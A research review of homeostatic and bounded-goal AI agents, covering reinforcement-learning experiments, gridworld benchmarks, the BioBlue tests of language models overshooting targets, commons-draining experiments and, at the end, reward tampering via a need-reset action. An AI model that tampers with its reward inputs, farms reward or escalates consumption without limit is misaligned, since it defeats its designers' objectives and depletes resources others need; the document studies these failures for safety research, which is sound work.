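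The theory predicts that cocaine should not attract an animal that is already at its set-point, yet most laboratory animals learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave the animals in need of stimulation. In the Rat Park experiment, rats in a large shared enclosure with plenty to do drank much less morphine than rats in standard cages. But Keramati and colleagues concede that they have no objective measure of this need apart from the drug-taking itself.

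They also argue that the rats must be planning. An animal that had only learned a fixed value for pressing the lever would keep pressing past its set-point until pressing became unpleasant, then stay away long after the drug had worn off. The simulated salt-deprived mouse described earlier behaved much like this, alternating between too much sodium and too little. Real rats press at a steady rate. An artificial learner can avoid these swings without planning if it receives its current needs as an input, because it can then learn different values for eating when hungry and when full.

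### Learning to balance several needs

Laurencon and colleagues gave a simulated agent six needs, for four resources and for relief from two kinds of fatigue. It lives in a closed two-dimensional space where each resource has a fixed location and never runs out. The agent can walk, run, turn, eat or sleep, but muscle fatigue stops it from running and eventually from walking, and after too long without sleep it can only sleep. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) calls a body like this "vulnerable", because neglecting a need makes that need harder to meet.

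The agent starts with no knowledge of its body or surroundings. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change, and another estimates its total discounted future drive. The agent usually chooses the action with the lowest predicted future drive, but sometimes acts at random to explore.

Laurencon and colleagues report that the trained agent finds the resources it needs. Their evidence is four maps of expected drive, as estimated by the second network. Each map is for an agent that completely lacks one resource and has met all its other needs. In each, expected drive is lower near the missing resource. So the agent has learned where to go for each need, but the maps don't show how it chooses between two unmet needs or whether it takes too much of a resource. The experiment had no other agent for comparison. Laurencon and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept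 and deliberately left out the usual techniques for improving learning.

Naoto Yoshida and co-workers have used deep learning to train homeostatic agents. In Yoshida (2018), agents trained with a single homeostatic reward learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, in some cases from visual input. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, their 2021 study of continuous motor control, described earlier, also found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is evidence for set-points, because it suggests that giving an agent a body with needs is not enough to produce homeostatic behaviour if its reward ignores those needs.

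The same source notes that Yoshida's training episodes ended when the agent's internal state strayed too far from the set-point. The agents therefore had little chance to learn to recover from severe need. In the CTCS-HRRL experiment, the agent kept foraging whatever its state.

Later work has varied the size and type of problem. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, combined motor control with high-dimensional input because earlier homeostatic studies had used only small problems. Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues (2023) studied nutrition, where both excess and shortage do harm, to try to explain three foraging strategies that biologists have identified in animals. Yoshida (2025) used a much simpler task, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs change, to study whether a homeostatic agent with memory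 can learn to adapt.

Even an agent that balances its needs perfectly may be hard to predict when someone adjusts its targets. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) calculated the best foraging strategies for an agent with set-points. Moving the set-point could make the best strategy change suddenly, even when the environment stayed the same. Better training would not remove these jumps, because they result from the objective itself. A designer who slightly lowers a target to make an agent more modest should therefore check how it behaves at the new setting.

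### One learner per need

Most of these agents combine all their needs into a single reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this design with one that has a separate learner for each need. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and sees only the nine squares around it. It has four needs, each with a set-point of 5 and a starting level of 0.5. Each step adds the resources on the agent's new square and subtracts 0.004 from each need's level. The agent can't decline to eat, so it has to walk away from a resource to avoid overshooting. Correcting an overshoot of one unit takes 250 steps without that resource.

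The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible move. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one per need, which together had as many adjustable parameters as the single network. It added up the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both agents learned during one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

The single learner did learn to stop consuming: in a preliminary test with various set-points, its levels over the last 1,000 steps averaged slightly below them. Early in training, however, it overshot its set-points and took longer than the modular agent to settle. Since the reward penalises overshooting, the overshooting was a failure of learning rather than of the objective.

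The single learner also needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration to perform at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need serves as exploration for the others, because when the need for water takes the agent to a new corner, the food learner also learns what is there.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed the fourth need at a level of 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three needs stable, but the single learner's were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. The researchers' longer 2023 study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, used a wider range of environments. Modular agents again coped better with change, and they maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs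 increased.

The two designs in the 2022 comparison differed in their objectives as well as their number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues used Keramati and Gutkin's drive function with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. With these values, a separate learner's drive is the square of its own gap, while the single learner's drive combines all four gaps, so a large gap in one need reduces the reward for meeting the others. The table shows how a need fixed at 20, which is 15 units from its set-point, affects the reward for closing a gap in one other need when the remaining two are at their set-points.

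| Gap closed | Separate learner | Single learner, fourth need at its set-point | Single learner, fourth need fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 units | 4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 4 units | 16 | 16 | 0.57 |

Fixing one need therefore removed nearly all of the single learner's reward for meeting the others. A perfect planner would still meet them, since a tiny gain is better than none, but a neural network's errors can easily be larger than such small differences. The unfamiliar reading of 20 may also have disrupted the single learner's behavior, although the modular agent's networks received it too. A fairer test would use the sum of the four squared gaps as the single learner's drive.

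Letting one need suppress another is hazardous because a single broken sensor or unreachable target may weaken the agent's training on every other goal. A plain sum of squared penalties avoids this, whether the agent learns with one network or several.

None of this work tested competition for resources. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent unlimited resources, and the resources in Dulberg and colleagues' grid never ran down. Each experiment also had only one agent, so it could take more than it needed without depriving another.

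### The same problems in active inference

Tschantz and colleagues (2022) also modelled bodily regulation, applying active inference to homeostatic, allostatic (acting before a need arises) and goal-directed control. A direct comparison with homeostatic reinforcement learning would require testing both kinds of agent on the same task. The experiments above didn't do this, because Laurencon and colleagues tested a single agent and both of Dulberg and colleagues' agents were reinforcement learners.

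Keramati and Gutkin consider homeostatic reinforcement learning and active inference similar in spirit, but note that their agent can reach stability only by calculating rewards and learning from them. An active inference agent doesn't need a reward, so the single learner's early overshoot is weak evidence about how it would behave, although it may make similar mistakes while it is still learning how its body works. Problems caused by the objective apply more directly to active inference.

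The bonus for tasty food is one of them. Suppose an active inference agent has a bell-shaped preference for its energy level, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a separate preference that gives sweet tastes a probability of 0.9 and their absence 0.1. A sweet meal then earns a bonus of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ whether or not the agent is hungry. If each meal provides 10 units and the agent looks one meal ahead, it will eat as though its target were 22 units too high. The entropy term, which discouraged the agent from over-guarding its paperclips, doesn't help here because it depends on the spread of the agent's predictions, not their centre.

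The designer could halve the standard deviation for energy, which would reduce the error to 5.5 units. But a narrower preference also gives the agent more reason to make sure of its supply, as the section on active inference showed.

Active inference may have an advantage when readings arrive late. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) assume that the animal senses its internal state perfectly and leave noisy sensing to future work, whereas active inference agents are designed to infer hidden states from imperfect readings. If the agent's model includes the delay, it can allow for food that hasn't registered yet and stop after four helpings instead of seven. Otherwise, it will overshoot like any other agent. A reinforcement learner with a memory could also learn to allow for the delay.

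Moving targets are a particular risk for active inference agents that learn their preferences from the outcomes they achieve. If a bonus keeps an agent 10 units above its preferred level, and each update moves the preferred level a tenth of the way towards the actual one, the preferred level rises by one unit per update. The agent stays 10 units above it, so its consumption grows until the food runs out or it reaches the designer's limit.

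## Do standard learning agents stop at enough and share?

The grid worlds in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* put two agents in competition and let the food run out. None of the experiments in the previous section did either. Pihlakas first published these grid worlds in September 2024 and revised them several times up to November 2025. Standard learning algorithms did very badly in them once the agent had a need to regulate. At least some of these agents were probably starving, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect greed.

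### The worlds and the learners

Each map has 7 by 7 squares, and a wall around the edge leaves 5 by 5 for the agent to move in. Pihlakas extended AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments that Google DeepMind published in 2017. DeepMind's maps had fixed layouts, but Pihlakas's version can also generate layouts at random, with separate sets for training and testing, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

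Besides the map, the agent receives readings from its simulated body, such as how much food is in its stomach. It receives a penalty for undersatiation if a reading falls below a lower threshold, and one for oversatiation if the reading rises above an upper threshold. The target is therefore the range between the two thresholds.

The simplest world has unlimited food and no penalties, and tests whether an agent can find its way around. In the one-need world, the agent still earns points for eating but also has to keep its food level in range. The two-need world adds drink, with its own pair of penalties. One further version adds gold, and another adds both gold and silver. There is no upper limit on either metal. The agent is supposed to collect the metals without going hungry or thirsty, and to collect both when there are two. Other worlds combine food with dangerous tiles or with predators,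 which wander at random and stay on top of the agent until it moves. The last two worlds have renewable food and shared food.

Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms:

- DQN is the deep Q-network from the previous section, which usually takes the move with the highest estimated future reward.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly but keeps each adjustment small, so that one misleading batch of experience can't ruin it.
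- A2C (advantage actor-critic) makes a move more likely if it turns out better than a second network predicted.

Each algorithm had 100 trials. In each trial, an agent trained for about a million steps and then went through 100 test episodes of 400 steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had only one trial, so its scores can't show how much results vary from run to run. (Pihlakas has also tested language models on similar tasks in text alone, which the next section covers.)

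For comparison, Pihlakas ran an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores per step. An asterisk marks figures from an earlier version of the paper, which tested only these two agents, over 1,000 episodes each.

| World | Trained agents | Random moves | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | About 19.9 (DQN) | 0.76* | 19.9* |
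| One need, changing maps | −91 to −92 | −90.75 | 8.2 |
| Renewable food | All below 9.04 | 9.04 | 0.95* |

DQN is nearly perfect when more food is always better. With one need, all three algorithms do slightly worse than moving at random, although a short set of rules does well. The rules also work with two needs, scoring 16.07 in the earlier version compared with −175.05 for random moves, so the tasks can be solved.

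### Greedy or starving?

According to the paper's abstract, the failures that the worlds illustrate include maximising a homeostatic objective without limit. But Pihlakas's published score combines the penalties for eating too much and too little into a single number, so an agent that never leaves the food and one that never finds it can both score badly.

Several agents score exactly −92.75 with one need and twice that, −185.50, with two. They most likely consumed nothing. An agent that never eats gets hungry on the same schedule in every episode, wherever the food is, so its score never varies. Different overeaters would be unlikely to have the same average to two decimal places, because they have to reach the food first, which takes longer from some starting points than from others.

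The doubling is stronger evidence. An agent that consumes nothing goes short of both food and drink, so it incurs the same penalty twice. An agent that overeats goes thirsty, because it can't stand on food and drink at once. Its score would combine a penalty for too much food, a penalty for too little drink and the points it earned by eating, and that total would be exactly twice the one-need score only by coincidence.

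The size of the score also fits starvation. An average of −92.75 over 400 steps totals −37,100, which is exactly what an agent would score if it lost nothing for the first 29 steps, while it was still full enough, and then 100 points on each of the remaining 371. Other penalty schemes could produce the same total. *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*, which documents older worlds in the same framework, says that the penalties can be constant or grow with the deviation. It also says that deficiency and excess have different unit values, which makes overeating and starving less likely to produce identical scores. The conclusion that these agents starved is inferred from the averages, and a record of what they ate could overturn it.

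The trained agents that scored between −91 and −92 are harder to interpret. With unlimited food, an agent that reaches the food quickly and stays there scores 19.9, so each step on food is probably worth 20 points. The random agent's score of 0.76 then means it spent about 4% of its steps on food, as expected with one food tile among 25 squares. If the rule-following agent's 8.2 points in the one-need world came entirely from eating, with no penalties, it ate on about 41% of its steps. The random agent therefore ate about a tenth of what it needed, and its score of −90.75 is what a nearly starving agent gets. The trained agents scored between that and −92.75, the score of an agent that apparently ate nothing, so they were probably short of food too. But an agent that ate at every step would also score about −91 if the penalty for excess averaged 111 points, and we can't rule this out from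 the combined score.

The points for eating also complicate the question of greed, because they add to the score alongside the two penalties, like Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food. If the penalty for excess were only 10 points a step, an agent that stayed on the food would gain 10 points a step even when overfull, more than the 8.2 that the hand-written rules earn by eating in moderation. Overeating would be the best policy for that score, and an agent that learned it would have learned its task correctly. Anyone testing for greed therefore has to check first that the total score favours stopping.

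### Why the learners might have failed

DQN learned to find food and stay there when food was unlimited, so something about regulating a need must have made the task harder. The agent now has to value the same tile differently depending on its body readings and leave it at the right time.

A standard learner can do that, as the single deep Q-network in the experiment by Dulberg and colleagues did when given enough random exploration. Their environment made the task easier in two ways. Each resource was spread over the grid in a smooth hill, so even the nine squares around the agent usually showed which way to walk for more. Their reward was also the fall in drive, so the agent was rewarded immediately whenever it consumed something it needed.

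Pihlakas's agents instead receive a penalty for as long as they are out of range. If that penalty is constant, a very hungry agent can learn little from it about whether it is doing the right thing. Suppose an agent is 50 units below the acceptable range and each mouthful supplies 2 units. It gets the same penalty after each of the first 24 mouthfuls, and only the 25th ends it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the points for eating should still attract a hungry agent to the food. A simple check would be to train the same algorithms in the same worlds with drive reduction as the reward. If they then learned to regulate themselves, the earlier failures would be weak evidence about goals with targets in general.

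How the separate scores are combined into one reward may also matter, because standard algorithms learn from a single number. *AI safety gridworlds*, the guide to the framework, describes an option that adds the scores together. *Building AI safety benchmark environments on themes of universal human values*, a project proposal by Pihlakas, argues against plain addition because an agent will then maximise whichever objective is easiest. That is a real danger when the scores have no upper limit, as with gold and silver, but less of one with food and drink, because a large enough penalty for going thirsty can outweigh the points for eating.

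### How to tell greed from failure

The framework can already record most of the evidence needed to settle the question. It logs each part of the reward separately, along with readings such as the agent's food level. An agent overate if most of its losses came from oversatiation, and starved if most came from deficiency. A trace of the food level would also show how the failure developed. An agent that eats too much and then avoids food until it is hungry again has learned something about regulation, even if its timing is poor.

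A more direct test would start a trained agent on a food tile twice, once with its food level at the upper threshold and once when hungry. An agent that eats when hungry and leaves when full is regulating its food level. One that stays in both cases is greedy, and one that leaves in both cases hasn't learned to eat when hungry. For DQN, the framework can also log the network's estimate of future reward from stepping onto each type of tile. A high estimate for food when the agent is already full would mean that the network had not learned to account for the penalty for excess.

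When a commenter on the project proposal called grid worlds too simple, Pihlakas gave a reason to start with simple worlds: if a model fails a complex benchmark, it may be unclear whether it could not perceive what was going on or its design was unsuitable for alignment. The one-need world is about as simple as such a test can be, but its combined score still doesn't show which of these explains a failure.

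Averages can hide the opposite problem, an agent that usually behaves well but occasionally fails badly. Pihlakas warned in the earlier version of the paper that an agent failing even once across many runs might be a considerable risk in long-term use. For a homeostatic agent, the worst food level in each episode would therefore be worth reporting as well as the average.

### Food that can run out

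In the renewable world, food tiles regrow at random places on the map. Regrowth slows when few tiles are left and stops for good when there are none. While the agent is eating on one tile, the other tiles can't produce new ones. An agent that heads straight for the food and keeps eating therefore destroys its own supply.

The random agent did better than every trained one because it is slow to find its first meal, and by then food has spread across the map. The hand-written rules find food quickly and barely account for regrowth. Over a 400-step episode, the random agent's average of 9.04 points per step adds up to 3,616, compared with 380 for the rules, which average 0.95.

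This result bears on resource grabbing because an agent can strip a shared supply without aiming to deprive others. But the score counts only food eaten, with no set-point and no penalty for excess, so the result can't show that a bounded goal fails to protect resources. Even a maximiser would let the food spread before eating if it planned well, because it would get more food in the end. The trained agents fell short of that plan, perhaps because an agent that eats the first tile it finds rarely learns how much food a full map yields. As in the one-need world, a low score could also come from eating too little. Counting the food tiles left at the end would distinguish this from stripping the supply.

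Adding a set-point would help only if the agents together needed less food than regrows. If a field produces 3 units of food a day and two agents each need 2, they will exhaust the field even if neither eats more than it needs. To protect the field, a designer has to make its condition one of the agents' goals or limit how much they may take.

### Food that another agent needs

In the sharing world, an agent earns cooperation points each time it lets the other agent reach the food. In the earlier version of the paper, the hand-written rules scored 20.75 and random moves scored −42.5, so a simple policy can do well here too.

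The scoring limits what a good result could show. This world has no penalty for oversatiation, so a full agent has no homeostatic reason to leave the food. If it steps aside, it probably does so for the cooperation points, which a designer could also offer to a maximiser. Part of the case for homeostatic goals is that an agent with enough will leave the rest for others. To test that, a designer would have to restore the penalty for excess, remove the cooperation points and measure how much the other agent eats. Varying the food supply would also help, because two agents with modest needs have no reason to compete when food is plentiful.

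These worlds also give an agent few ways to secure resources for later. It can strip the map of food or refuse to leave a tile, but it can't build a store or a fence. *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments* includes an idea for a harder test called "The dark sea", credited to Joel Pyykkö. The map would have no boundaries, and an agent with a limited task could fortify its patch against unknown attacks. The test would measure whether the agent finishes its task or keeps expanding and fortifying forever, like the agent in the first section that kept adding guards to its 100 paperclips. Pihlakas also plans a world in which an agent can create helpers, some well behaved and others with insatiable appetites, and must learn to create only the well-behaved ones. That would test whether an agent with bounded goals stays restrained when it delegates.

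### What carries over to active inference

Pihlakas did not test an active inference agent. If the standard learners starved because they failed to learn from penalties, that finding doesn't directly apply to an active inference agent, because it plans with a model of its body and surroundings. With an accurate model and a preference for a moderate food level, it could work out that it should eat when hungry and leave when full. It could still fail if it had to learn the model first and rarely found food while doing so.

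The renewable world would be a more revealing test, because the harm from eating too fast comes much later. An agent that plans only a few moves ahead may eat the last tile even with a perfect model, since the resulting hunger comes after the last move it considers. The computation needed to plan further ahead grows quickly if the agent compares every possible sequence of moves, as the agents of Torresan and colleagues did. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 sequences of four moves but more than a million sequences of ten.

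## Do language models keep to target ranges over long tasks?

People often assume that language models are less prone to runaway optimisation than agents trained to collect reward, because language models are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this assumption in *BioBlue* on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models long since replaced by newer ones. They did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

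BioBlue keeps the themes of Pihlakas's grid worlds, in which GPT-4o mini was tested in a single trial, but removes the map. The model reads a few numbers and replies with one or two, so it can't starve from failing to find food.

### Four tasks in text

Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each task. After every action, it saw the new state and a separate reward for each objective, along with all its earlier actions and their results. The model received the rewards only as text and was not retrained on them.

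The first task is to harvest potatoes from a field that regrows. The instructions explain that the field regrows more when more potatoes remain, that an empty field never recovers, and that the harvest should not vary much. The published logs fit this rule, where $S_t$ is the stock and $a_t$ the harvest:

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(20,\ (S_t - a_t + 1)^{1.1}\right)$$

The stock starts at 10. Once it reaches the limit of 20, the model can take 5 potatoes at every step indefinitely, because the remaining 15 grow back to 20. If it takes 6 each time, the stock shrinks, slowly at first and then faster.

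In the second task, the model regulates one quantity in a simulated body by deciding how much to eat. Food is unlimited. The level changes by the amount eaten plus a random fluctuation $\varepsilon_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The model can't eat a negative amount, so when the level is too high it has to wait for the fluctuations to bring it down. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target, and outside that range the penalty is 10 points per unit of deviation. Suppose the level is 12 units below the target and the next fluctuation is zero. Any meal from 3 to 21 units avoids the penalty. If the level is instead 12 units above the target, eating nothing leaves it there, while a meal of 5 units raises it to 17 above and adds 50 points to the penalty. In the grid worlds, the points for eating might have outweighed the penalty for excess. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta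 explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, their online post about the study, that the rewards here follow an inverted U, so the model never gains by overshooting.

The third task has two such quantities, each with a target of 100. They don't affect each other, and the model can eat any amount for either, so it never has to trade one off against the other.

The fourth task has two open-ended goals. The model divides up to 10 units per step between them, and each further unit given to a goal earns less than the one before. In the published runs, the goals' totals start at 110 and 120. The best policy is to make the totals equal and then split the units evenly. In half of the tests, the instructions include a hint that balancing the totals is beneficial.

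### Where the models held steady and where they escalated

Both models largely succeeded with one regulated quantity. Failures were rare and showed no runaway pattern.

Neither model did well in the potato field. GPT-4o mini rightly let the stock grow to 20 but then harvested too little. In one run it was still repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 at the end, an average of 3 potatoes per step when it could have taken 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth, though it did not empty the field. By the rule above, a model that always leaves just 5 potatoes can harvest only about 2 per step.

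With two regulated quantities, both models sometimes pushed one of them far above its target. In other runs, a model stopped correcting one quantity as it drifted, and in one run it neglected both. With two open-ended goals, both models often pursued only one. The hint reduced these failures considerably but did not eliminate them. The table shows five of the published examples.

| Task | Model | When the failure began | State after 100 steps |
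|---|---|---|---|
| Two regulated quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity 227 above target |
| Two regulated quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | One quantity 10,978 above target |
| Two regulated quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One quantity 131 above target |
| Two open-ended goals, no hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two open-ended goals, with hint | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

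In the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 10 units for a quantity already 10 above its target. From step 31, the amount it consumed grew by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25, and reached 325 by step 99. If the penalty was the same as in the single-quantity task, the model lost about 110,000 points on the final step alone. Yet it was still regulating the other quantity. When that quantity fell to 6 below its target at step 99, the model consumed exactly 6 units for it at step 100.

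Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure began as a sensible correction. The first goal's total was behind, so the model gave it 5 units, then 6, 7 and 8, until the totals were nearly equal at step 7. It then kept increasing the amount, to 9 and then 10, and gave the other goal nothing for the rest of the run. If returns are logarithmic, a unit would by the end have been worth seven times as much to the neglected goal as to the favoured one.

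### How often did this happen?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose labelled the failures by hand and did not publish failure rates. They say the models "frequently" behaved well for many steps before drifting, and Pihlakas and colleagues add that some runs were successful to the end. Their tables show excerpts chosen to illustrate types of failure, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each type was.

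Labelling by hand also leaves room for judgement. In one labelled excerpt, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied only with 0 or 7 for each quantity. At step 15 it ate 7 units for a quantity that was 1 unit short, and random fluctuations later carried that quantity to 15 above its target. The model overshot the target, but it then correctly ate nothing more for that quantity over the next seven steps. This is a much milder fault than eating 325 units when already thousands of units over target.

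In the comments on the post, one reader objected to calling these failures "utility monsters", because philosophers use that term for a being that gets more benefit from each resource than anyone else does. Pihlakas changed the label to "runaway optimiser". Another reader asked for example prompts and said the result would be important if the methods supported the interpretation. The revised paper prints all the prompts. Pihlakas also argued that individual logs are more informative than averages, because runs fail at different times and on different goals, and successful runs mask the failures. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but one can still count how many of the ten runs failed.

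### Maximising, copying or failing to wait

One explanation is that the models have a hidden tendency to maximise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models fall back on "more is better" when uncertain, perhaps because of the reinforcement learning in their training. They also suspect that training combines separate objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, in a plain weighted sum. Under such a sum, putting all 10 units into one goal is as good as splitting them. The sum could explain why a model neglects one of two open-ended goals, but not why it overshoots a target.

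Another explanation is that the models copy their own earlier actions. A language model continues patterns in the text it has been given, and after 50 steps most of that text is a record of what it has done. A later revision of *BioBlue* favours this explanation.

The logs fit copying better than maximising. Food was unlimited in the runaway with 325-unit meals, so a maximiser could have asked for a million units at once, but the model added 5 each time. Both runs with open-ended goals also changed by one unit per step before getting stuck at 10 and 0. In the run that went wrong at step 42, the meals shrank near the end from 10 to 9 to 8 and eventually to 3, while the level was more than 200 units too high. A maximiser would have had no reason to shrink them, and a regulator should have stopped completely. GPT-4o mini's 2, 3, 4 cycle in the potato field is also a repeated pattern, and it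 led to harvesting too little.

The design of the task also makes habits look like greed. In the published excerpts, the random fluctuations range from −7 to +5, so they probably lower the level by about 1 unit per step on average. A model that repeats any meal larger than that will push the level up without limit, whatever the cause of the habit. It can't eat negative amounts, so no habit can push the level down as dramatically. A fairer test would let the model remove units as well as add them. A model that was only copying should then sometimes push the level down without limit, while one with a bias towards more should not.

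The models may also be biased against doing nothing, since an agent that has been asked to act may treat 0 as a failure to respond. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes giving inaction a positive label to see whether that helps. This bias can't be the main explanation, because the single-quantity task also required waiting and both models managed it. They also replied with 0 for one of the two quantities in many of the steps where the other was growing out of control. In the run that failed at step 67, GPT-4o mini had eaten almost nothing for one quantity for several steps, bringing it down from 48 above its target to 31, just before it began eating 5 units at a time.

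Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider a drift in the model's internal state, similar to stress or boredom in people. They cite a study in which stressful prompts changed how well models performed. That study varied the wording of prompts, so it doesn't show that a long, repetitive task has the same effect.

None of these explanations accounts for why the models succeed with one quantity, and the later revision of *BioBlue* leaves open why they fail only with several objectives. Copying should be possible with one number as well as two, although two numbers give the model more to keep track of and more patterns to repeat.

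### A test of copying

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, provide independent evidence that a model's earlier mistakes can lead it to make more. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. With a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, due to the length of the text alone. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were just as susceptible to these errors, but models that reason in text before answering were not.

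This supports the copying explanation for models like the two in BioBlue, neither of which is a reasoning model. Copying doesn't explain the first mistake, because BioBlue's runs often began with dozens of good steps. A random slip may be enough to start a pattern that later steps continue.

The most direct test would remove the history from the model's input. BioBlue's tasks don't require it, since the current level is enough to determine the best action. If a model that sees only a level of 300 above target stops eating, then seeing its own earlier actions probably caused the overeating; otherwise, something else is wrong. Pihlakas includes this test in the follow-up proposal and notes that continued eating would be an important result in its own right.

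To address the lack of failure rates, the proposal also describes a "Runaway Index" that would score how often and how early runs fail. A program would flag a run when the model maximises one objective for more than a set number of consecutive steps while a simple hand-written rule would do otherwise. Pihlakas would check these flags against human labels. Other tests would insert runaway behaviour into the history to see whether the model continues it, remind the model of its instructions, or return it to an earlier point in the run. These are all still plans. If any of them works, it would matter for Wen's proposal to build active inference agents out of language models.

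### What newer models do

The published BioBlue results cover only GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody has shown whether current models have the same fault. Evidence from other tasks suggests that reasoning models would do much better. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, when allowed to reason, could complete more than 2,100 steps of the running-total task in a single reply. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can keep a simple counter accurate over long runs if they write it down and read it back at every step. The best rule for a regulated quantity is hardly more complicated than keeping a counter, since the model only has to consume the shortfall, or nothing if there isn't one.

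Agents can still miss a target amount in longer tasks, and not always by exceeding it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct valid items. Agents could declare the job finished too early or submit the same item twice. A controller that tracked verified progress raised success to 69–78% on one type of task and eliminated duplicates. On another type, where standard agents never succeeded, tracking the remaining work raised success to 25–50%. Agents can also still get stuck in loops of repeated retries. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on biology research tasks, these loops were 2.2 times as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among attempts overall, and none of the 65 attempts in the top-scoring group got stuck in one.

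*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of restraint, though it uses a resource that regrows rather than a target range. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each run ten times in every condition. Each copy had to keep its own electricity supply going and could draw from the reserve only what it still needed after using its own battery. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity, but no instruction to protect the reserve or cooperate.

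When the reserve could regrow as fast as the four copies needed energy, all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. In the scarcest condition, the copies together needed 11 units a round and the reserve could regrow at most 9.17. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the copies could have closed the gap by each cutting about 0.46 units from a nightly demand of 10. They drew too much instead, and over the run the reserve averaged 39 to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest.

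The rules capped each request at what the copy needed, so these models were not trying to consume without limit. They saw only the current state, so they were not copying their earlier actions either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient planners and calculate that even purely selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%. Bounded needs did not protect the reserve when the models gave too little weight to later rounds.

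Prompting can help with this kind of problem. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. The prompt makes each agent first work out whether others are competing for the same resource. Each then asks for 10 tons, which leaves 50 tons to grow back to 100. The agents arrive at this catch without discussion, by calculating what the lake can support. A set-point for their own consumption would not have given them that figure.

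## Does a bounded reward protect against tampering?

A hungry agent can lower its drive by eating or by resetting its hunger gauge. Resetting the gauge is reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the function's input if it corrupts the information the program receives. In one of the paper's examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

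In reward farming, the agent repeats a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, without making progress on its task. It does not tamper with the measurements.

A cap on the total reward should make both less attractive. Metoyer tested this with a homeostatic reward, and a standard learning algorithm often failed in both ways despite the cap.

### Three needs and a reset button

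The tests used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. It earns up to 1 point for solving the task, with faster solutions earning more, and nothing for failing.

To help the agent learn, Metoyer gave it three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door relieves the matching need completely. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and at each step the agent receives the fall in drive as a reward, added to the task reward.

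One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it set all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately earns $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ points. Metoyer classes it as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

### The best policy presses reset and still solves the task

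Because the rewards telescope, 0.75 is also the most total reward that the needs can provide over a whole episode. An agent that never solves the task can't get more than that, however often it presses.

Solving the task gives more reward. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve, for a task reward of 0.98, or 0.83 with Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99. Pressing reset at the start adds almost another 0.75. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the best solving route tried with the reset available returned at least 1.46. These routes included one or two presses of reset, at the start and sometimes again just before the goal.

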